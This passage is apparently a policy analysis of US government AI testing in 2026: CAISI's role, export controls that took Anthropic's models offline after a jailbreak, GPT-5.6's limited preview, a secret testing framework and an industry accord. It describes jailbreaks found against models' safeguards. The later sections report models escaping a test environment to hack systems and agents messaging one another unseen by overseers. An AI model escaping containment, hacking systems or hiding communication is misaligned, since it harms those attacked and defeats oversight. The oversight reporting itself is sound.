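According to the Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They were partly right, because CAISI had tested models' hacking abilities since 2024 with help from the NSA and CISA. But CAISI had no known part in deciding who got a model early, and a classified benchmark can include techniques that CAISI couldn't put in an unclassified one.

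Trump added to the overlap on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Axios reported that it gave agencies until October to set up a partnership with frontier AI companies to share threat intelligence and conduct joint red-teaming. According to the Congressional Research Service, the officials responsible for working with industry on security include the Director of National Intelligence, whose office had missed out on a testing centre in May. The memorandum also involves the Energy Department, which has the government's expertise on nuclear weapons.

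### How one model would pass through both

Suppose a company with a CAISI agreement plans to give a new model to selected partners on 1 October and put it on sale on 1 November. If it cooperated fully with both programmes, the process might go like this:

1. In August the company gives CAISI a nearly finished version and a reduced-safeguard version. CAISI tests how far the model could help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons, bringing in other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. It tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to change.
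2. The company also asks whether the model is covered by the order. Officials run the classified hacking tests and give an answer, perhaps without the scores.
3. If the model falls below the threshold, the order's process ends there. CAISI can keep testing until 1 November and after the model goes on sale.
4. If the model passes the threshold, the company can give the government access from 1 September, 30 days before the partners get it. During September the two sides choose the partners.
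5. The partners start using the model on 1 October to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The public gets it on 1 November.

The second step is awkward because officials can't tell whether a model is covered without testing it or seeing someone else's results. The order's 30 days and confidentiality terms apply only to covered models. Unless the framework sets separate terms for the initial check, the company would be handing over a secret model without the promised protection.

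CAISI and the lead agencies could also disagree about a model's hacking ability. Such a disagreement would be useful if they compared results, since one of them might have missed something. Biden's 2024 memorandum gave agencies 30 days to share their results with the institute, but Trump's order has no such deadline.

A model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing toxins would fall below the order's threshold, so it would get neither the 30-day period nor the stage with selected partners. Only CAISI would test it for that danger, under unpublished terms. This is the largest gap in the order, and it is odd because officials were worried about biological weapons as well as hacking that month.

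A company without a CAISI agreement, such as Meta in June, could take part in the order's process, which would test its model only for hacking. The White House excluded open-weight models from that process in August, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

On 30 September, the company in this example might still be disputing a serious finding with the NSA. The Brennan Center concluded that the company could apparently go ahead anyway, but would know it risked legal and financial trouble with the administration. The order has no procedure for settling such a dispute or extending the 30 days.

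### CAISI is told to stop publishing

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and Gizmodo didn't name the other officials.

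The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern would explain why officials wanted to keep some findings secret, but not why the pause was linked to the order, which has nothing to do with biology. Officials may also have wanted to keep CAISI from publishing its own assessments of models while the NSA was still deciding which ones to worry about.

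CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. In July, two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research. The companies could therefore still get its advice, but the public would hear less about what it found.

White House spokesperson Liz Huston didn't confirm or deny the instruction. She told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success", and gave Axios the same answer when asked about CAISI's absence from the order.

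The halt probably affected reports on Chinese models most, because CAISI had published little about American ones. CAISI had released its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, less than six weeks before the halt. The halt did not break any known promise to the public. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

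CAISI and the British institute still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the halt wasn't complete. But the Journal had described a pause during the order's implementation, and in November ABC News was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The White House completed the testing framework in August and also kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

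### Secrecy and Senator Budd's objection

The administration has not publicly defended the halt in detail, but there are reasonable arguments for it. A report on a model's hacking ability can help attackers if it describes a working jailbreak or shows which model is best at a given kind of attack. If some of the tests come from the NSA, even a list of what a model failed to do could show a foreign government which techniques the agency considers difficult. Companies may also be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if they know the results will stay private.

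These are strong reasons to withhold attack methods and test questions, but much weaker reasons to withhold everything. The UK AI Security Institute had published overall scores for Mythos and GPT-5.5 that spring, and both models' developers had published their own. Few attackers who had read the British score for a model would learn much more from CAISI's.

In a letter to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued that CAISI should publish its findings. He wrote that American AI benefits from a "healthy and competitive ecosystem" of researchers and testing organisations, which could build on those findings, and cited CAISI's research on DeepSeek as an example of useful public work.

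In his letter, Budd praised the NSA's expertise, supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure, and conceded that adversaries might steal American technology or disrupt it with malicious prompts and corrupted data. He asked only that CAISI be able to publish "to the extent possible". Four days later, the Office of Senator Ted Budd issued a press release with a firmer headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

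His argument is most convincing for Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and test one, including criminals and foreign governments, so withholding CAISI's results mainly hurts American businesses that can't run such tests themselves. On 13 August Khanna, a Democrat, added a complaint that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on how Chinese models manipulate content, even though it was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" under the White House's own Action Plan. That wording gives officials some room to refuse, but publishing a count of Communist Party talking points would be of little use to hackers.

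The main reason to publish results for American models is that the companies have a stake in them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the leading labs had good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". He argued that the government therefore needs to be able to evaluate models itself. Unless some of the results are public, a customer or a hospital's security team can't check a company's account against the government's.

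The Associated Press, in the November story that ABC News carried, compared AI testing with car safety testing, where government researchers crash cars and publish the data. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a detailed hacking report might help someone attack a network, while a crash rating doesn't help anyone cause an accident. CAISI could publish scores and withhold the details, much as the two institutes did in 2024 when they reported scores but didn't release working attacks.

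Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios appears to have answered Budd publicly. Kratsios came closest on 22 July, when he told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and needed to recruit skilled people for temporary government postings. But FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported no comment from him on letting CAISI publish again.

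Cairncross defended the order at the Black Hat security conference on 4 August. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information between government and industry, and said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). That is an argument against writing rules for AI companies, but Budd had asked for test results, which put no obligations on anyone. If models change as fast as Cairncross said, the results are most useful when published promptly.

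## June and July 2026: the government restricts Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. CAISI tested both companies' models, so these events are the first real evidence of whether its findings affect what the government does.

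### From Amazon's discovery to the shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

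Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Jassy told Bessent the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models were a concern.

The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Lutnick's letter followed at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, with no exception for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that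 night after realising what the letter meant. Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But the public lost Fable three days after its launch, and the Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5.

### The legal power behind the letter

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explained that the Commerce Department often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

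The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second power matches the reason Lutnick gave, since the letter warned of exploitation by Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

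Mayer Brown found several parts of this novel:

- The department treated the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not one, and Congress was considering a bill to extend its powers to remote access.
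- It applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner in the world.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. The department's best answer is that the danger was real, and Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. That is a reason to keep the models from Chinese and Russian spies, but not to require a licence for a Canadian paralegal.

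### Why the administration acted

The jailbreak alone is a weak explanation. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that the abilities Amazon described were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

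Some officials had wanted controls before Amazon found anything. The NSA was pushing for them before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the controls to concerns about China. That explanation fits the wording of Lutnick's letter at least as well as the jailbreak does.

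Politics may have played a part too. Fortune (2026) cited an Axios source who said it hadn't helped that Anthropic asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's research, because the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic was also still fighting the Pentagon in court. But dislike of Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because the White House was on much better terms with OpenAI and restricted its model two weeks later.

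President Trump personally authorised the controls and put Lutnick in charge, as Quartz (2026) reported. Other officials pulled in different directions:

- **Bessent** had passed on Amazon's warning, but then joined chief of staff Susie Wiles in pressing the Commerce Department to reopen access.
- **David Sacks**, by then an outside adviser, supported the controls but wrote that Anthropic should be able to resolve the problem easily.
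- **Ryan Baasch**, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms that the industry would like.
- **Sean Cairncross**, the National Cyber Director, took part in the talks and thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

### CAISI's part in the shutdown and the return

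Transformer described CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the tests appeared to have little influence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, implied a larger role for CAISI when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

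Kessler was defending a disputed decision, and he didn't say what CAISI had tested or what it found. Saying that CAISI assesses risks also doesn't mean that it recommended the controls. The government had only about a day between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter. CAISI could have reproduced one jailbreak in that time, but it could hardly have compared Fable thoroughly with its competitors. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but didn't say whether it ran them before the letter.

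There is better evidence that CAISI influenced the terms on which the models came back. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where Fall held technical meetings. According to the same official, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, so the company made more. The heads of the agencies involved then approved the changes one by one.

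On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

The main fix was a new classifier to filter requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

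Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the Commerce Department to act, and its evaluation is less likely to have been the reason for shutting the models down. CAISI could still have had reason to reject the first fixes, because strong safeguards can have a flaw worth fixing. CAISI hasn't published its own account, so its opinion of the safeguards is known only through Anthropic, which built them.

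Transformer's description therefore fits the decision to impose the controls better than the decision to lift them. CAISI seems to have had some say in what Anthropic had to fix, though pressure from Bessent and Wiles probably affected how soon the models returned.

### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 partners first

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said the government asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

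The limited preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners would get access and that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to a staff memo by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI called its decision voluntary, but said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026).

CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available two days later.

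| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status before the restriction | Released | Not yet released |
| Form of the restriction | Legally binding letter | Request |
| Who issued it | Commerce Secretary | National Cyber Director's office and White House science office |
| First limited access | 26 June, Mythos 5 only | 26 June |
| General release | 1 July, Fable 5 only | 9 July |

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). CAISI's testing may have improved the model, but outsiders can't tell which changes came from CAISI, or whether they concerned the model or only the list of early customers. Altman did call the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*).

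Much more is public about the British tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2, and the newer version of Mythos in 6. The "Mythos-like" label was fair by that measure. But Irregular, the private testing company, found Sol only on par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger.

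The safeguard results are harder to reconcile with how the government treated the two companies. In every round of testing, the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking that worked against OpenAI's safeguards, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as writing exploits. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The government restricted two of Anthropic's models over a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal one for Fable.

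The comparison is imperfect because the British testers could see inside OpenAI's safeguards in ways that a real attacker couldn't, and because CAISI may have had unpublished results that were better for OpenAI or worse for Anthropic. But on the public evidence, the severity of the jailbreaks does not explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request.

### Voluntary testing and compulsory powers

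A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when to release their models. Trump's June order rules out compulsory licensing under the new testing framework, but Anthropic had needed an export licence for nearly three weeks. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

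Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the June order. A company can still legally refuse to be tested, but it has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, and refusing would have been a serious risk.

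The threat makes voluntary testing more effective because it gives companies a stronger reason to take part and to fix what testers find. Critics objected that it also makes the scheme unpredictable. A company can't plan a launch around a 30-day window if an official can withdraw the product after the window ends. The Brennan Center pointed out that the department acted before the order's testing process could have started, and warned that the administration might cut short its own testing period in future.

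Taking part in tests had not protected Anthropic from restrictions either. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. But the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac. If so, Anthropic had let officials test the model but had not taken their advice.

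Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It complained that the letter gave no details of the danger, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases because no company knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, also objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

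A senior administration official told Politico, in a report cited by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning had come without notice. Both accounts could be true if the hours of begging all took place that Friday. Kessler told Congress that letters of this kind, unlike licence applications, don't need review by other departments, and that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more security.

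The best argument for the letter is that it was fast. If a jailbreak really had let anyone use Mythos-level hacking skills, officials couldn't have left the model online for months while they wrote a rule. But the government should still follow a public standard when it uses emergency powers.

Anthropic began drafting part of a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. This part would score jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. These promises are more specific than anything NIST announced in May, but they include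 no minimum testing period.

### Fall resigns

Chris Fall's resignation as CAISI's director became public on 20 July, eleven days after GPT-5.6 went on general release. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department gave no details of the circumstances. He wrote that the White House had recently raised the standing of CAISI's work, which makes the timing odd. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as CAISI's acting director.

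A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In his August letter to Lutnick, Representative Khanna mentioned reports that the White House had ousted Fall, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. Little public evidence supports either version. The department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 13 August Khanna was still asking for one.

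## August to December 2026: a secret framework, a company accord and a renamed centre

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the testing framework President Trump had ordered in June had been completed by its 1 August deadline. The White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. In July two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, and Anthropic had then found that its own models had broken into companies too.

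The framework would probably not have prevented these break-ins. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* described the models as still in internal testing. The order's 30-day window comes just before a company gives a model to its first outside partners, so a company could run a dangerous model internally for months before the window opened.

### Who has seen the framework

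OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies will get the details.

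The June order shows which subjects the framework must cover, such as confidentiality and the choice of trusted partners, but outsiders don't know the terms. Even some people at the briefing felt they had received little guidance on how it would work. Others said this was because the framework was still changing as the technology develops, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Officials may have finished a document by 1 August but left many practical questions for later.

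CAISI's part in it is also unknown. Transformer wrote in July that the office would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the White House's voluntary standards. The order doesn't mention CAISI, so that role would have to come from the unpublished framework or an informal arrangement.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy. They have good reason to be, because the order lets the government help choose which organisations get a powerful model first, and a small company can't argue for a place on the list without knowing the criteria. The three companies that commented on the draft are also the small labs' largest competitors.

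Open-weight models were exempt, at least at first. Officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering including them, and on 12 August WIRED reported a plan to do so once such models reached frontier-level ability, according to the Center for AI Safety. It isn't clear whether the White House has carried out that plan.

The exemption was becoming harder to justify. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. By that estimate, an open-weight model as good at hacking as April's Mythos Preview would appear between August and November. Meta also planned to release the weights of its new Muse Spark 1.2 model soon. Meta had no agreement with CAISI in June, so unless it had signed one since, neither testing programme would have covered that model.

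### The reasons for secrecy

The order classifies the hacking tests, which officials had good reason to keep secret, but it doesn't classify the framework. Even so, the White House official told Axios that leaving something unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

People familiar with the briefing defended the secrecy to Mitchell by citing national security and noting that the document was still evolving. National security is a good reason to withhold a list of attack techniques or the exact threshold, but a much weaker reason to withhold a notice period or an appeals procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

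The argument about change isn't convincing either, because a government can publish a document and revise it later, as NIST does with its own guidance. Companies most need a written version when the rules keep changing, because they plan releases months ahead. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

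The critics had little in common politically. Senate Democrats wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for a detailed public framework. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, called the decision not to release the framework disappointing. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also attacked the decision in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

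Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether officials treat companies alike. In June the government forced Anthropic's models offline over a narrow jailbreak but only asked OpenAI to limit its launch. If the procedure were published, outsiders could at least ask whether officials had followed it next time.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that the offices involved can't claim executive privilege and that a final decision like this is plainly a public record. But the law lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice. The administration may have weakened its legal position by announcing that the framework was complete, since a finished policy is harder to withhold.

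CBS News reported in September that the framework was still secret, and no text appears to have come out since. The White House published an accord with AI companies in September and a list of deadlines in December, but these concern the companies' own controls rather than how the government tests models.

### American agencies before the British institute

When officials finished the framework in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The British government didn't respond when Axios asked about this. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute did. The companies evidently complied, because the institute went 17 days without access to new models.

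Neither company was in a good position to refuse. The Commerce Department had shut down two of Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI had accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The British institute couldn't insist on access, because it relies on the companies' goodwill.

There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies go first. If a model can break into a system that the US military uses, US officials will want to know before another government does, even that of a close ally. The request also fits the June order, under which the US government sees a model before "other trusted partners".

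This leaves the larger institute with less time. If a company sets aside 30 days for outside tests before a release and the British institute has to wait for 17 of them, it has 13 left to find problems and check the fixes. It has found some universal jailbreaks in hours, but other weaknesses took months of work with the developers to find. The two institutes could avoid the problem by testing at the same time, much as they did in 2024, and keeping any classified American findings separate.

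### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump published on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

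1. **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The risks include hacking and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure their models don't break into systems on their own.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
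3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Large banks have long managed financial risk in a similar way, with separate people to run the controls, check them and report to the board. Unlike the government's testing, the accord covers training and internal use, which is when July's break-ins happened.

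The accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Each company reports red-team results to a committee of its own board, whereas Biden's 2023 order required developers to report them to the government.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the White House's work on AI, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned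 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The intelligence agencies had therefore gained much influence since May, when the White House abandoned a plan for a testing centre in the office of the director of national intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director, now chairs the force. He, three vice-chairs and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met the six companies on 3 December. None of these five officials comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main civilian testers.

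At that meeting the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines. The table is based on the White House statement as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce when and how it will introduce technical controls |
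| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That view is fair because outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. They will find it harder to tell whether the auditor has done anything useful, since there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

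The auditors are due a month before the companies need to have minimum standards, so in January an auditor may have little to check a company against. The companies will also write those standards themselves.

The new controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", a phrase from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these areas and that there are no clear penalties for a company that misses a deadline.

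### Auditors that the companies hire

An external auditor under the accord and a government tester might use some of the same techniques, but they have different jobs and answer to different people.

| | External auditor under the accord | CAISSI's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays them | The company | The government |
| Main question | Do the company's controls work? | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? |
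| Who gets the findings | The board committee | The company and other agencies |
| Access to classified knowledge | None announced | Through the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None |

A company could pass an audit and still have a model that worries the government. For example, an auditor might confirm that the company tests whether each model would help with biological weapons, records the results and investigates the bad ones. But the audit wouldn't show whether the test questions were hard enough, which an expert with access to classified information could judge better.

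An auditor could also find things that CAISSI would miss. CAISSI usually sees a model shortly before release, while an auditor inside the company could look at how staff isolate unreleased models and whether anyone reads the alarms. In the months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages without the company's knowledge, according to the Center for AI Safety. A pre-release test probably would not have uncovered this, but an auditor who examined the company's internal monitoring might have noticed that it was failing.

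The main weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for auditors known for leniency. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but a federally created board has registered and inspected those firms since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, while AI auditors have no such overseer.

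There are also few firms with the right skills. Outside groups such as Irregular and SecureBio already test models for OpenAI, so some of the new auditors may come from such groups. A firm that has helped to build a company's tests would be a poor choice to audit them, but the White House hasn't announced any rule against choosing one.

It is also unclear whether the government will see the audits. If it does, the findings could reach the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving their customers and whose chairman is a leader of the task force. That might make the audits more effective, but it would also give companies a reason not to put the worst findings in writing.

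### Microsoft stays out

Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord. The accord and CAISI's agreements therefore cover different groups of companies:

- **Both:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. (In December the White House listed Musk's company as SpaceX.)
- **Only an announced CAISI agreement:** Microsoft.
- **Only the accord:** Meta and Nvidia.
- **Neither:** Amazon.

The accord therefore covers two developers of open-weight models that may still be outside the government's voluntary tests. Microsoft, by contrast, has agreed to let two governments test its models and attended the August briefing on the framework, but it has no deadline for hiring an auditor.

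Microsoft may still have some influence on how the accord works. Faisal reported that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Microsoft founded in 2023 with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### A new name and an informal line to the White House

CAISI almost certainly became CAISSI on 29 or 30 September. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On the afternoon of 30 September, NIST edited its general page on the subject, which dates from 2017 and is now headed "Super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department site. NIST also updated CAISSI's careers page that day.

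More importantly, it emerged on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources. The story called CAISSI an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, which overstates its independence, because CAISSI sits inside NIST and no statute protects it from interference.

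The arrangement raised concerns about the office's independence. A test is useful partly because the tester has no stake in the result. The White House has had strong feelings about some of the companies, above all Anthropic. If a White House adviser dislikes a company, a CAISSI scientist might feel pressure to describe an ordinary jailbreak as a serious one. Scientists could also feel pressure to play down a problem if the White House wanted an American model on sale before a Chinese competitor.

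The informality makes this harder to detect. A director's formal instruction usually leaves a record that Congress can ask about later, but a phone call from a White House aide may not. White House officials had already told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, so outsiders have little chance of noticing if a finding changes between the laboratory and the president's advisers.

On the other hand, the office's problem in the summer was that too few people listened to it. Regular contact with the White House could let officials hear the technical evidence before they act. This wouldn't be entirely new, since Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the office in the spring.

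Such contact would be less worrying if CAISSI published its main findings. An adviser could still argue with the scientists about what to do, but would find it much harder to change the findings without anyone noticing.

The office also lacks a permanent leader who could resist such pressure. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became the office's acting director after Chris Fall resigned in July, and the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have named a successor. The head of CAISSI officially reports to the director of NIST, so Raman would report to himself while he holds both jobs.

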